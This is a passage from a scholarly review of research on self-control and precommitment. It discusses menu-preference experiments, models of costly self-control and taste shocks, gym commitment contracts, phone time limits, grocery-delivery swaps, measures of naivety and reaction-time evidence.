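Toussaert calls people with the first ranking self-control types. They made up 36% of participants when identified by ranking alone and 23% with the payment test. Three menus can be ranked in 13 ways, counting ties, so random answers would have given about nine participants this ranking. The lower figure is safer because 18 of the 43 people identified by ranking alone would not give up even a cent or a minute to have the story removed. Only three participants had the ranking of someone who expects to give in, although in the standard models of changing preferences, only such a person would want fewer options.

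The proportion may be very different in other settings. *Temptation and Self Control* (Dean, 2022) describes an experiment by Dean and McNeill in which 124 people chose between payment contracts for solving sums. Seven (6%) preferred a contract with fewer options, and 43 (35%) preferred one with more. That experiment had no story to distract people from the sums, and participants had more reason to be unsure how many sums they would feel like solving.

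### Giving in five times in six

A ranking with "both" in the middle could also come from someone with the same u as in the example who never makes an effort to resist and gives in whenever the temptation is strong enough. If they expect to read the story five times in six and to work the other time, "both" is worth (5/6 × 4) + (1/6 × 10) = 5 to them on average, the same as it was worth to the person who always resisted. They would also pay 5 to have the story removed, but because they fear they would read it.

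The match follows from a general result that Dekel and Lipman proved in *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence* (2012). They showed that a model of random giving-in can reproduce any ranking of menus that fits Gul and Pesendorfer's formula. In their construction, the person chooses the option with the highest v + A·u, where the weight A is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The variation in A represents a taste shock, a random change in what a person wants between planning and acting. In the example, work scores 10A and the story scores 5 + 4A, so the person works only if A is above 5/6.

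The proof uses the change in the best available score as A rises from 0 to 1. At each value of A, the score grows at a rate equal to the u of the option the person would choose. Its total growth is therefore the average u of what they end up with, which is the value that someone who gives in at random assigns to the menu. The total growth also equals the final score, which is the highest u + v, minus the initial score, which is the highest v. This difference is Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, and in the example it is 10 − 5 = 5.

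More rankings of menus would not help tell these two people apart, so identification fails with choices among menus, as it did with choices among options. Their later choices do differ, since one always works and the other usually reads. Dekel and Lipman also show that if two such people make the same later choices and agree about single options, the one with self-control costs has the stronger desire to restrict the menu. For example, if the person without such costs always worked, the menu "both" would be worth 10 to them and they would pay nothing to shorten it.

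Toussaert's lottery provided the later choices by leaving 87 participants, including 27 of the 43 self-control types, to choose during the task whether to read the story. One of the 27 read it, compared with 15 of the other 60. Under the stricter classification, the figures are one of 16 and 15 of 71, and the difference is no longer statistically significant. One lapse among 27 people is compatible with an underlying rate as high as about 19%, which allows for occasional lapses but is far below five in six.

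The participants' expectations agreed with what they did. Toussaert paid them $2 for correctly guessing what another participant with the same ranking would do, because if she had paid them for predicting their own behaviour, they might have changed it to fit the prediction. Only one of the 43 self-control types guessed that this person would read the story. When she asked about their own behaviour, without paying for accuracy, 40 of the 43 thought they were very or quite unlikely to read it.

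If participants wanted the story removed because they feared lapsing, even slightly, those who thought a lapse more likely should have been willing to pay more. But self-control types who considered a lapse very unlikely would pay 15 cents on average, while those who thought it more likely would pay 13 (with minutes converted to an equivalent price). Interest in the story made a clearer difference, with those at least somewhat interested willing to pay 20 cents and the rest 7. Self-control costs would produce this pattern, because a more tempting story is harder to resist.

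This part of the evidence is suggestive at best. It comes from only 43 people. Toussaert found that the amount they would pay was on average close to the earnings they could expect to lose by reading, but the two amounts were almost unrelated across individuals. The setting may also have made it easy to resist reading. The task required constant attention, it was obvious that reading could cost money, and people made all their decisions within two hours. A longer wait or a less absorbing task might have produced more lapses among people who had expected none.

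Toussaert also looked for a direct sign that resisting the story took effort. Of the participants without access to the story, 52% answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 32% of those who could choose to read it. The gap was still 19 percentage points after she adjusted for how people's rankings affected their chances of getting each menu. It was only marginally significant, and the experiment was too small to measure such differences well.

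### One ordering over menus or two in conflict

Gul and Pesendorfer treat the person in their model as undivided, with one complete and transitive ranking of menus and preferences that do not change between morning and lunchtime. To include the later choice, they extend the ranking to combinations of a menu and the option picked from it. In the example, working with no story available is worth 10, working with the story available is worth 5, and reading the story is worth 4 whether or not the person could have worked. One ordering of these combinations explains both the choice of menu and the choice from it, so the structure is flat. In *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (2002), they call the model time consistent and contrast it with models in which preferences change over time.

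Their reading has the practical advantage of making it clearer whether taking the hamburger off the menu helps the person. If the morning self and the lunchtime self have different preferences, as in Robert Strotz's 1955 model, removing it may help one at the expense of the other. Someone with a single ordering is better off without it.

If the same act counts as a different option on each menu, one ordering can normally fit anything, but set betweenness limits how the menu can affect an option's value. The rankings alone show that at least 49 of Toussaert's 120 participants violated it, because they ranked "both" above the two single options or below them. The flat model can therefore fail, and it did for these participants, although it fits the self-control types.

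Other economists see two orderings in the same formula. Bénabou and Pycia (2002), cited by Dekel and Lipman, showed that the value of a menu can be the outcome of a costly struggle for control between the present self and the future one. The title of Nehring (2006), *Self-Control through Second-Order Preferences*, refers to ranking one's own preferences. On a layered reading, u is the ordering the person endorses, u + v is the one they act on when choosing, and v is the one temptation alone would favour. A person who wants u to govern might have the metaranking u, u + v, v.

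Both readings predict the same choice of menu and the same choice from it, so Toussaert's experiment cannot distinguish between them. It provides evidence that some people find it unpleasant to resist temptation and would pay to avoid having to. It does not show whether they also think the temptation should not govern them.

Calling u the person's "own" view assumes an answer to that question. In the model, u is only how they rank options when each is alone on the menu. The word "own" adds that they stand by this ranking when it conflicts with what tempts them. That is plausible for a smoker who keeps cigarettes out of the house. It would be wrong for an employee who blocks every news site because she is anxious about falling behind, but who thinks on reflection that the anxiety is the problem and that she ought to read the paper. She could choose the same menus as a colleague who is proud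 of working hard. Both have a u that puts work far above reading, but she would place that ordering at the bottom of her metaranking.

For the self-control types in particular, one ordering may be enough. Nearly all of them worked even when they could have read the story, so u and u + v agreed about what to do, and removing the story would have changed only how the work felt. Paying to remove it could be like paying to silence a noisy radiator, which involves no inner conflict. Someone who foresaw the distraction could even have wanted to prevent it just to earn more. Participants who had to choose gave about 0.4 fewer correct answers on average than those without access to the story, a difference worth 80 cents, and the most that anyone could pay to replace one menu with the next was 50 cents. *Preference over preferences* raises a related concern, that menu choices depend heavily on what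 people want from the outcomes and so do not isolate how they value the act of choosing.

Curiosity is a desire, unlike a distracting radiator, and the most curious people would pay the most to be free of the story. But they may have objected to their curiosity only because it came at a bad moment. To learn whether they would rather not be curious about such things at all, Toussaert would have had to ask them.

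The reverse mistake is also possible, since people with layered preferences may never restrict their options. Noor's *Temptation and Revealed Preference* (2011) drops the assumption that temptation makes people want a smaller menu, because people can already feel tempted when they choose the menu and may then keep the hamburger on it. Noor instead looks at what people choose when the consequences are far away, on the hypothesis that distance separates what he calls normative preference from temptation. This could reveal a conflict that menu choices miss. Treating the distant choice as the one the person endorses still requires an assumption, because someone who is not hungry may also underrate a good lunch.

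Kőszegi and Rabin describe another case in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007). A person might be happier with no candy available but never turn down the chance to have it, because that would mean admitting they are too weak to resist. They choose between menus just as someone who is not tempted at all would. Gul and Pesendorfer exclude this possibility by assuming that anyone who picks the larger menu cannot be better off with the smaller one. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that no choice can test this assumption, and recommend using other evidence about well-being alongside choices.

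## Paying to be bound: gym contracts and phone limits

Toussaert's participants could give up no more than 50 cents or ten minutes to have a story removed. Other researchers have asked people to risk or forgo larger sums to restrict what they do over several weeks, and this looks like the strongest evidence of layered preferences that choices can provide. A person who has a single ordering of the things they might do, and cares about nothing else, gains nothing from having fewer options, so they would only lose money by paying to remove some. Someone who pays anyway may simply find resisting temptation unpleasant, as in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, or they may expect to act on an ordering that they would rather not act on.

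### Contracts to exercise more, and less

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, studied 1,248 members of a university gym in the American Midwest. (The commitment in the title is precommitment, not Sen's kind.) In an online survey, members chose between $80 outright and $80 paid only if they went to the gym on at least 12 days in the next four weeks. The conditional offer could never pay more than the outright one, and it paid nothing to members who went on fewer than 12 days. Even so, 49% chose it.

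Economists have often taken such results as proof that people know they will exercise less than they would like. To test this, Carrera and colleagues also offered the reverse, a choice between $80 outright and $80 only if the member went 11 times or fewer. About two thirds of the members considered similar pairs of offers with thresholds of 8 and 16 visits.

| Threshold | Chose the contract for reaching it | Chose the contract for staying below it | Chose "below" among those who chose "reach" |
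|---|---|---|---|
| 8 visits | 64% | 34% | 47% |
| 12 visits | 49% | 31% | 43% |
| 16 visits | 32% | 27% | 43% |

People who took the contract for more gym visits also tended to take the one for fewer. At the 12-visit threshold, 43% of them did, compared with about 20% of those who turned down the contract for more, a correlation of roughly 0.25. Some people may want to spend less time at the gym, but a person who wants to make themselves go more often has no reason to accept a penalty for going.

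Inattention does not explain this, since only 3.5% of members failed a question designed to catch it. Members also did not confuse the two contracts. Even among those who chose both, people who expected to visit frequently thought they were more likely to meet the first condition and less likely to meet the second. Members who expected to exceed the limit by four visits were almost as keen on the contract for fewer visits as everyone else, although they would have had to give up $80 or change their habits.

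Carrera and colleagues conclude that many people choose a contract because they misjudge its value or feel social pressure. Some people like to say yes to an offer, feel that they should, or assume that a researcher would not propose something useless. When the answer can only be yes or no, even errors equally likely in both directions inflate demand for an unpopular option. Suppose 5% of people want a contract and everyone gives the wrong answer one time in ten. Then 14% will choose the contract: 4.5% who want it and answer correctly, and 9.5% who don't want it and answer wrongly. The people most prone to such errors will often accept both contracts, which explains the positive correlation.

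A contract's effect on behaviour does not show that the person wanted to be bound. Carrera and colleagues assigned the 12-visit contract to some members at random. It added about 3.5 visits among those who had said they wanted it and 4.0 among those who had not. In *Put a bet on it*, Spika, Wickström Östervall and colleagues found that offering members a contract with their own money at stake raised visits to a Stockholm gym by 21%. That result is useful for getting people to exercise, but money can change people's behaviour whether or not they have a second ordering that favours the change.

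### What one more visit is worth

Carrera and colleagues also used a measure that does not depend on yes-or-no answers. They asked members how often they would go to the gym over the four weeks if paid nothing, $1 a visit, and so on up to $12 a visit. They then asked for the largest fixed payment members would give up for each incentive, under rules that made it in members' interest to answer honestly.

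Suppose a member expects to go 10 times unpaid and 11 times at $1 a visit. If she is content with that forecast, the incentive is worth about $10.50 to her. She would collect $10 for visits she was going to make anyway. She would make the eleventh visit for $1 but not unpaid, so after accounting for her time and effort, she gains between nothing and $1 from it. The midpoint is 50 cents. Suppose instead that she would give up $12.50 for the incentive, $2 more than it is worth to someone content with the same forecast. Since the incentive would get her to the gym one more time, she would pay $2 to make herself go once more.

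On average, members valued each additional dollar of incentive per visit at $1.20 more than contented people with the same forecasts would have. They expected an additional dollar to produce about 0.67 more visits, so they would pay about $1.78 to make themselves go one more time. These figures exclude the first dollar, because people who like to accept offers may overvalue any incentive compared with none. Members would give up $18.30 on average for that first dollar per visit, although they expected to earn only $12.92 from it.

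Errors distort this measure less, because some people offer too much and others too little, and these mistakes tend to cancel out in a large group, though not for an individual. A third of the individual estimates were negative, which, taken literally, would mean that the member wanted to exercise less. The results are therefore good evidence that some members wanted to change their behaviour, but they don't reliably identify which ones.

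Members also stated a goal for the four weeks, which was on average 3.3 visits above their forecast. This gap resembles the one between ideal and forecast in the survey on restaurant certificates. Members with a larger gap would pay more to change their behaviour. The amount they would pay was much more weakly related to their choice of contract. Members for whom this amount was one standard deviation higher were only about three percentage points more likely to take a contract for more visits.

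By the same standard, the contracts were a bad bargain. About 35% of the people who wanted the 12-visit contract and received it missed the target and lost $80. The average loss was therefore $28 for about 3.5 extra visits, or $8 a visit, while members valued an extra visit at $1.78 on average. Some had probably accepted because they were too confident about how often they would go. When Carrera and colleagues told members that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week, fewer took the contracts for more visits, even though they were willing to pay more to change their behaviour.

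### When being bound has a price

The researchers supplied the $80. In the studies of penalty contracts that Carrera and colleagues reviewed, an average of 22% of people accepted a contract when their own money was at stake, and 47% when researchers supplied the money. The studies differ in other ways too, but having to risk their own money should discourage people who accept a free restriction only because they don't mind it.

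*Working over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2015) provides a clearer comparison. Participants divided tedious tasks between dates, first in advance and then again when the work was due. Judging by these decisions, about a third were present-biased, meaning that they put off more work than they had planned. Yet 59% accepted a free device that favoured their earlier plan over their later one. People who postponed more work were also more likely to want the device, so free acceptance was not all noise. But as Carrera and colleagues note, demand fell substantially once the device had even a small price, so many of those who took it for free evidently did not care enough to pay.

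In *Alcohol and Self-Control*, Frank Schilbach (2019) studied 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, for three weeks. Many of them drank during the day. Drivers chose between money they would receive in any case and payments that depended on passing a breathalyser test. More than half were willing to give up money to get the incentive to stay sober. They made the choice more than once, so they could learn what it was like to live with the incentive. In a 2015 study of data-entry workers by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, the workers who accepted penalties for low output tended to be those whose effort was inconsistent over time, but this pattern appeared only after repeated experience with the contracts.

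Even people who stake their own savings may misjudge what they are agreeing to. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2020) offered low-income savers an account in which they chose their own instalment plan and their own penalty for missing it. Savings rose considerably on average, but 55% of clients defaulted and lost money. John suggests that many had chosen penalties too small to keep them to the plan. A client who defaulted may have sincerely wanted to save, but the penalty they chose is a bad measure of how much they wanted to.

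### Limits on one's own phone

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested phone time limits that people could adjust as they went along. In 2020 they followed 1,933 American adults who used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones for an average of 153 minutes a day. A tracking app recorded everyone's use, and it also let a random 60% set daily time limits on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. Most of these users could get extra time on request when they reached a limit, in some cases only after a delay of up to 20 minutes, while the rest could not override it. Setting limits was optional and unpaid.

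About 89% of participants with access to the limits set them strictly enough to have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits in the last three weeks of the experiment. Over 12 weeks, access to the limits reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%. About half of the time saved went to other apps on the phone.

After three weeks with the limits, users chose between keeping them for three more weeks and giving them up for various sums of money. They turned down $4.20 on average to keep the limits. About 58% would give up some money, and 20% would give up more than $10. A user with no inner conflict might also pay a little, because the app warned users five minutes and one minute before time ran out, which would help anyone who loses track of time. But people who wanted to use their phones less, or who scored higher on a questionnaire about addiction, tended to value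 the limits more.

Allcott and colleagues give three reasons why the doubts about gym contracts apply less to their results. Their participants set and kept limits for 12 weeks instead of accepting an unfamiliar contract once. Use of the limits correlated strongly with other signs that participants expected trouble with self-control. And a measure like the one based on payments for gym visits gave an even larger estimate of the trouble they expected. This measure used the value participants placed on a bonus of $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their phone use over three weeks. When weighing the bonus against a fixed payment, 24% said they wanted to give themselves an incentive, even if it might mean less money.

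These are good answers, but social pressure could still have played some part. The surveys encouraged people to set limits that matched the screen time they had described as ideal, and Allcott and colleagues expect that the effect would have been smaller without this guidance. They also did not offer a device that pushes people to use their phones more, so they could not count the participants who would have accepted any device offered.

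The most quoted result is that self-control problems cause 31% of use. Allcott and colleagues get this figure from a model in which people value each minute of use more when they pick up the phone than they did beforehand, a difference they call temptation. If the limits remove all of it, temptation directly accounts for 22 minutes a day. But using these apps also forms a habit. People who received the bonus cut their use by 56 minutes a day while it lasted, and their use was still down by 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after it ended and by 12 in the three weeks after that. In the model, someone who gives in less today therefore wants to use the apps less tomorrow. Including this effect raises the 22 minutes to 48, or 31% of use.

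Participants vary widely around the average. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They caution that the data come from the first months of the pandemic, before short videos became so popular, and from volunteers who don't represent all American adults.

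The 31% attributed to "self-control problems" is the share of use that people would have ruled out in advance, and an observer needs a further reason to treat the advance view as the one they endorse. The way people handled their limits provides some evidence. If people had followed them strictly, the limits would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day. The actual reduction was less than half of that, mainly because users kept asking for more time. Yet only about 4% switched the limits off for good, so many people kept restricting the next day's use while overriding the current day's limit. A passing mood can explain signing a contract once, but not leaving a limit on for 12 weeks after experiencing what it is like to reach it.

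The limits also brought people's use closer to what they called ideal, but their score on a well-being survey rose by only 0.04 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The bonus raised it by 0.09, mostly because people could concentrate better. Allcott and colleagues note that a 2025 experiment in which people stopped using Facebook or Instagram for an additional five weeks found a similarly small gain of about 0.05. Gains this small are weak evidence either way, since people can endorse a way of living that doesn't make them happier.

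### Binding oneself to indulge

In all these studies the restriction favours restraint: more exercise, less drinking, less time on the phone. But some people bind themselves to indulge, as Ran Kivetz and Itamar Simonson described in *Self-Control for the Righteous* (2002), so an observer cannot assume that people endorse the stricter of their two orderings. Some of their participants chose a luxury prize, such as a spa treatment, over cash of equal or greater value. A winner who took the cash could have bought the luxury with it and kept any change. Refusing the cash makes sense for someone who expects to be too prudent with it, spending it on groceries or putting it in the bank, and wants to prevent that. Kivetz and Simonson found such choices more common when the prize was unlikely or far off, so that the indulgence felt less real.

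People can use precommitment to protect either the strict ordering or the lax one, depending on the person and the occasion. They do not necessarily endorse the ordering they protect. They can restrict a later choice because they act first, and acting first does not give a preference more authority. Carrera and colleagues estimate that the 12-visit contract cost the average person who took it $18.69, judged by the preferences people have when planning ahead. They acknowledge that this standard, though common, is controversial.

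A person may also bind themselves without fearing that their willpower will fail. In the experiments reported in *Conquering the inner couch potato*, participants could commit in advance to a larger reward that required effort or waiting. Their decisions were more consistent with trying to maximise their motivation than with guarding against failures of willpower.

Like the employee who blocks news sites out of anxiety, a gym member can pay to strengthen a motive he rejects. Suppose he is ashamed of his body, but believes he already exercises too much and wishes he could stop caring how he looks. He plans his week out of shame, so he pays $2 for an extra visit, just as a member annoyed by his own laziness might. He is then paying to suppress the preference ordering he endorses.

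## Choices reversed under temptation: an experiment with grocery deliveries

People can act on two different orderings without trying to restrict themselves. Someone may order fruit for next week and then swap it for crisps when the delivery arrives. If both foods were available both times, no single ordering of the foods fits both choices. An observer may think the person endorses the ordering that ranks fruit above crisps, because the person chose the fruit calmly and made the swap with the crisps in view.

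### Swapping the fruit

Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, recorded such swaps among 389 customers of two grocery shops in low-income neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles. The customers signed up for a free home delivery service and did not know they were in an experiment. Each chose ten $1 items from a list of 20 foods, half fruits and vegetables and half sweets or salty snacks. A week later the delivery person brought the order, along with some extra foods from the same list, and unexpectedly offered up to four exchanges. The exchanges could only produce baskets that customers could have ordered a week earlier.

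During these surprise offers, which some customers received twice, 177 customers (46%) made at least one swap. They changed 203 baskets. In 91 of these, the balance between produce and snacks stayed the same, as when someone swaps one sweet for another. Of the other 112, 96 (86%) ended up with fewer fruits and vegetables. The changes were small. Averaged over all deliveries, including those with no swaps, a basket lost about 0.2 of a fruit or vegetable and gained 59 calories on a total of roughly 3,000.

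Before a later delivery, customers could ask to be held to their order, which meant the delivery person would bring no extra foods. This precommitment was free, and 53% asked for it at least once.

| | Chicago | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 218 | 171 |
| Made a swap at the first delivery | 38% | 39% |
| Later asked to be held to an order, among those who had swapped | 22% | 59% |
| Later asked to be held to an order, among those who had not | 40% | 90% |

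The wording and timing of the offer may explain part of the difference between the cities. In Chicago, an assistant phoned a few days before the delivery and asked whether to bring extra items. In Los Angeles, customers decided right after placing the order, and the assistant told them that either answer was no trouble. But in both cities, people who had swapped were less likely to ask to be held to their next order. Across all the surprise offers, 44% of those who had swapped asked for this, compared with 60% of those who had not. Sadoff and colleagues suggest that people with the largest self-control problems may be the least aware of them.

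### Siding with the earlier choice

That interpretation treats the advance order as the person's real view and the swap as a lapse. It has some support from customers in Los Angeles, who rated how much they liked eating each food and how often they felt they should eat it. Sadoff and colleagues estimated that being a fruit or vegetable counted for about 43% less in the liking ratings than in the "should eat" ratings. The swaps moved baskets away from what people felt they should eat and towards what they liked.

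Customers could evidently rank the foods in two ways, but the ratings do not show which ranking they would want to guide their choices. "Should", like "ideal" in the survey on restaurant certificates, may refer to a norm that the person doesn't much care about. The advance orders have a similar weakness. Customers placed the first one at a table in the shop with a research assistant present, so they may have ordered what a sensible shopper would.

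Economists usually judge such cases by the preferences people have in advance, because they regard later departures as mistakes. Sadoff and colleagues point out that "this is simply tradition" and try to judge each case by the customer's other choices instead. They estimate how much each customer values fat, carbohydrates, protein and being a fruit or vegetable, using only the foods that the customer chose both times or left out both times. They then use the estimates to score the foods that the customer swapped. By this measure, 102 of the 203 changed baskets were worse than the original order and 101 were better. The estimates for each person are rough because they rest on about 20 foods, but they give no general reason to favor the earlier choice.

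### A consistent shopper who changes their mind

A person with a single preference ordering may also swap foods because they learn something between ordering and eating, such as how hungry they are. Among explanations that assume a single ordering, such taste shocks are the main rival to temptation. Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, use an example with two snacks to show that random shocks can push people systematically in one direction, although Sadoff and colleagues argue that they should not.

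Suppose that on 80% of days a person would get 1 more unit of utility from an unhealthy snack than from a healthy one. On the other 20% they feel stuffed and crave something light, and the healthy snack is better by 5 units. If they have to order before knowing what kind of day it will be, they should choose the healthy snack, because 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. They will then want to swap it for the unhealthy one on 80% of days.

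Now suppose that 38% of a population are in this position when they order, while the other 62% already know how they will feel. Everyone in the first group orders the healthy snack, as does a fifth of the second, for a total of about 50%. On the day, only 20% want it. About 30% of the population swap the healthy snack for the unhealthy one, and nobody swaps the other way. Strack and Taubinsky chose these figures to match the averages in a 1998 experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, which economists often cite as a standard case of preference reversal.

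The swaps all go one way because people ordering in advance have to consider how much they will want each snack, while a count of swaps records only how often they want each one. Nobody in the example is tempted or regards the swap as a lapse. Someone who does not yet know how they will feel would refuse to be bound to the healthy snack, because having to keep it would lose them 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 units on average.

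Strack and Taubinsky prove a theorem that extends this to choices among more options. The options are a finite set of points on a line, such as the number of fruits and vegetables in a basket of ten. The observer knows the person's complete advance ranking of these options and how often each possible ranking occurs on the day. Every ranking on the day is strict and single-peaked, meaning that the person has one favourite and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. A person is consistent if their advance ranking follows from the expected utility of each option on the day, calculated with the correct probabilities. Under these conditions, a consistent person could have produced the data unless, for some pair of options x and y, the person ranks y at least as high as x in advance but always ranks x above y on the day. If the observer knows only part of the advance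 ranking, they must also rule out longer cycles of such conflicts.

A ranking of two foods shows which one someone prefers on a given day but not how strongly. If they prefer the fruit on one day in a hundred, the observer can suppose that on that day they prefer it a hundred times as strongly as they prefer the crisps on any other day, which would justify ordering the fruit. With more options, single-peakedness ensures that a similar adjustment works for all pairs at once.

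Showing inconsistency by this standard is hard. Suppose a customer's favourite basket in advance has seven fruits and vegetables. If the observer knows nothing else about the advance ranking, they can rule out that the customer is consistent only if the customer would always end up with fewer than seven, or always with more. In the grocery experiment, however, customers left 57% of baskets unchanged when they received a surprise offer. Actual foods differ in more than one dimension, but Strack and Taubinsky show that a consistent person can also produce any data in which every option is sometimes the favourite on the day. In the statistical model that Sadoff and colleagues fitted to their data, every option is sometimes the favourite on the day.

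Sadoff and colleagues used that model to test whether chance could explain the swaps, and rejected that explanation at every conventional level of significance. But the test assumed that random shocks had the same distribution in advance and on the day, so it didn't allow for shoppers learning something in between. Their other checks are more informative. Swapping had almost no correlation with becoming very hungry (0.07) or with having more children present at delivery than at registration (0.03). This is evidence against two obvious kinds of shock, although a four-point hunger scale would miss a craving for something salty.

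They also found that people who swapped once were more likely to do so again, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.33, and took this as a sign of stable preferences. Strack and Taubinsky square the same correlations and conclude that stable differences between people explain only 4% to 11% of the variation in swapping. Taste shocks could explain much of the rest.

### Putting a price on the swap

The observer doesn't know how strong each preference is, so Strack and Taubinsky propose measuring that strength in money. Researchers would ask people, in advance and on the day, how much money they would give up to get the snack they prefer. The money would come out of a later payment, so its value to the person doesn't depend on how hungry they are. If the sums are small enough for each dollar to matter equally, and the value of money doesn't depend on which snack they get, a consistent person's advance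 valuation must equal the average of their valuations on the day.

Suppose someone would give up $1 in advance to get the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. On the day, they would pay $1 for the unhealthy snack 80% of the time and $5 for the healthy one 20% of the time. On average, the healthy snack is then worth (0.2 × 5) − (0.8 × 1) = $0.20 more to them than the unhealthy one. Taste shocks cannot explain why they valued it at $1 more in advance. Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin used this approach in 2019 to study how much tedious work people would do for a later payment. In the version of their paper published in 2026, Strack and Taubinsky conclude that studies of revised choices need stronger assumptions than researchers may have realized, but that inconsistency can be identified where preferences can be "priced out" in this way.

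Someone who failed this test would not necessarily have layered preferences. A person who always underestimates how hungry they will be would fail it, because the theorem assumes correct beliefs. Someone with the single ordering over menus and choices that Gul and Pesendorfer describe, for whom resisting the snack is unpleasant, could also fail it. And if the person does have two orderings, the prices would show how far apart they are but not which one the person would rather act on.

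### People who do not expect to give in

Even the most suggestive requests to be bound, from customers who had made a swap and then asked to be held to their next order, may be weak evidence of layered preferences because the restriction was free. The gym members who accepted opposite contracts show that accepting a free restriction can reveal little about what a person prefers.

The customers who swapped and did not ask to be bound are even harder to interpret. They may be consistent shoppers who found the exchange useful, or they may have two orderings and endorse the one they act on at the door. They may also endorse the advance order and wrongly expect to stick to it next time. Economists call people who make this mistake naive, and people who correctly foresee their own behaviour sophisticated. Naive people see no need to be bound, so not asking is weak evidence against layered preferences.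 Naivety is a less plausible explanation for customers who had swapped only days before, but they may have regarded that swap as an exception.

To separate these cases, an observer needs to know what people expect of themselves. Ahn, Iijima and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural Characterizations of Naivete for Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, define sophistication and naivety using only choices. Suppose someone will choose between fruit and crisps later and will take the fruit half the time. They are sophisticated if, in advance, they are indifferent between keeping that choice and accepting a fair coin toss between the two. They are naive if they would rather keep the choice, because they expect to take the fruit more than half the time.

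*Anticipating preference reversals* (Le Yaouanq, 2015) uses the same idea to measure how naive people are about their future choices. The researcher varies the chance of fruit in the lottery until the person is indifferent between the lottery and choosing for themselves. If that chance is 80%, they expect to take the fruit 80% of the time. If they then take it only 50% of the time, they are naive by 30 percentage points.

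Le Yaouanq tested the measure on memory instead of food. He recruited 171 people online who could earn 40 cents a day for ten days by logging in to a website, without reminders. At the start, they chose between this arrangement and a lottery that would pay the 40 cents with a given probability whether or not they logged in. They made this choice for 21 probabilities from 0 to 100%, and one of their answers applied to a randomly chosen day.

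On average, participants valued the arrangement as if they expected to log in on 82% to 86% of days, but they logged in on 58%. By this measure, 56% were naive, 29% were sophisticated and 15% were too pessimistic. All but one of the 50 sophisticated participants either logged in every day or never did. Of the 110 people who missed at least one day, 95 had overestimated how often they would log in. Over just ten days, some of these people may simply have been unlucky. If each day was independent of the others, chance is an implausible explanation (at the 1% level) for 60 participants (35%). Le Yaouanq also allowed for people who thought they would either remember every day or forget entirely, and estimated that at least 47% of the sample were naive.

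He chose memory because nobody prefers forgetting to being paid, so it is clear which outcome participants wanted. This is less clear with food, and the measure can go wrong when people have good reasons to change their minds. Suppose a woman is well nine days in ten, and going to the gym is 2 units better for her than staying at home when she is well but 4 units worse when she is ill. She correctly expects to go on half of her healthy days and never when she is ill, or 45% of the time. Compared with never going, always going is worth (0.9 × 2) − (0.1 × 4) = 1.4 units to her, and deciding each day is worth 0.45 × 2 = 0.9 units. She is therefore indifferent between deciding for herself and a lottery that sends her to the gym with a probability of 0.9/1.4, or 64%. Because 64% is 19 points above her forecast, the measure makes her look naive even though her forecast is correct.

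The same error could arise with groceries, where the choice of a snack may depend on how someone feels that day. Le Yaouanq suggests asking people once they know what they would want on reflection and are unsure only whether they will do it. A dieter who doesn't know how much exercise she will get could answer after her run but before dinner. This timing would not help someone who thinks it is fine to give in when the cake looks unusually good, because she finds out how good it looks only when she is already tempted.

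### Slow choices and mental effort

Some researchers have looked for the conflict in how people choose. Dual-process theories in psychology distinguish a fast, intuitive system from a slow, deliberate one. If a shopper takes longer to pick fruit than crisps, we could easily conclude that the slow system overrode the fast one, and then that fruit is the choice the shopper endorses.

In *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (2015), Ian Krajbich, Björn Bartling, Todd Hare and Ernst Fehr criticised this use of response times. They relied on models in which a person gathers noisy evidence about the values of two options until the balance in favour of one reaches a threshold. The process is the same whichever option wins, and it takes longer when the options are close in value.

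Suppose a shopper likes the snack better than the fruit in every pair, but only slightly better in half of them. In a simple version of the model (thresholds at 1 and −1, noise with a variance of 1 per second, and an average drift of 0.5 per second for close pairs and 2 for the others), close pairs take 0.92 seconds on average and the others 0.48. Because the evidence is noisy, the shopper picks the fruit in 27% of close pairs and 2% of the others. Nearly all the fruit choices therefore come from close pairs, and fruit choices take 0.90 seconds on average, compared with 0.67 for snack choices. The slower fruit choices look like successful self-control, although this shopper has a single preference ordering and picks the fruit only by mistake.

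Krajbich and his co-authors found the same thing in two sets of experimental data. Neither type of choice was systematically faster once they accounted for how close the options were in value. They could also reproduce, remove or reverse the link that earlier researchers had reported between speed and selfishness by changing the payoffs in a cooperation experiment.

Later work adds detail but still doesn't support the simple inference. Fadong Chen and Krajbich (2018) had people divide money under time pressure and found that generous people became more generous and selfish people more selfish. They explain this with a single decision process that starts out biased towards one option, a bias that matters more when there is little time to gather evidence. Nicolette Sullivan and colleagues (2015) tracked people's mouse movements as they chose foods and found that taste began to influence the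 choice about 195 milliseconds before healthiness did. This may help explain why someone who decides quickly at the door ends up with crisps, but taste and healthiness could still both feed into one preference ordering.

Response times may be more useful as a measure of how strongly people prefer one option to another. In *Time Will Tell* (2021), Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer showed that response times can help an observer recover preferences from noisy choices without assuming how the noise is distributed. They could in principle help to test the taste-shock account. In the two-snack example, that account requires people to want the healthy snack intensely on the few days when they want it at all. Choosing it quickly on those days would fit the account, while long hesitation would count against it. The comparison would be hard to interpret, because people may also decide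 faster on some days for other reasons.

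## Regret after giving in and after holding back

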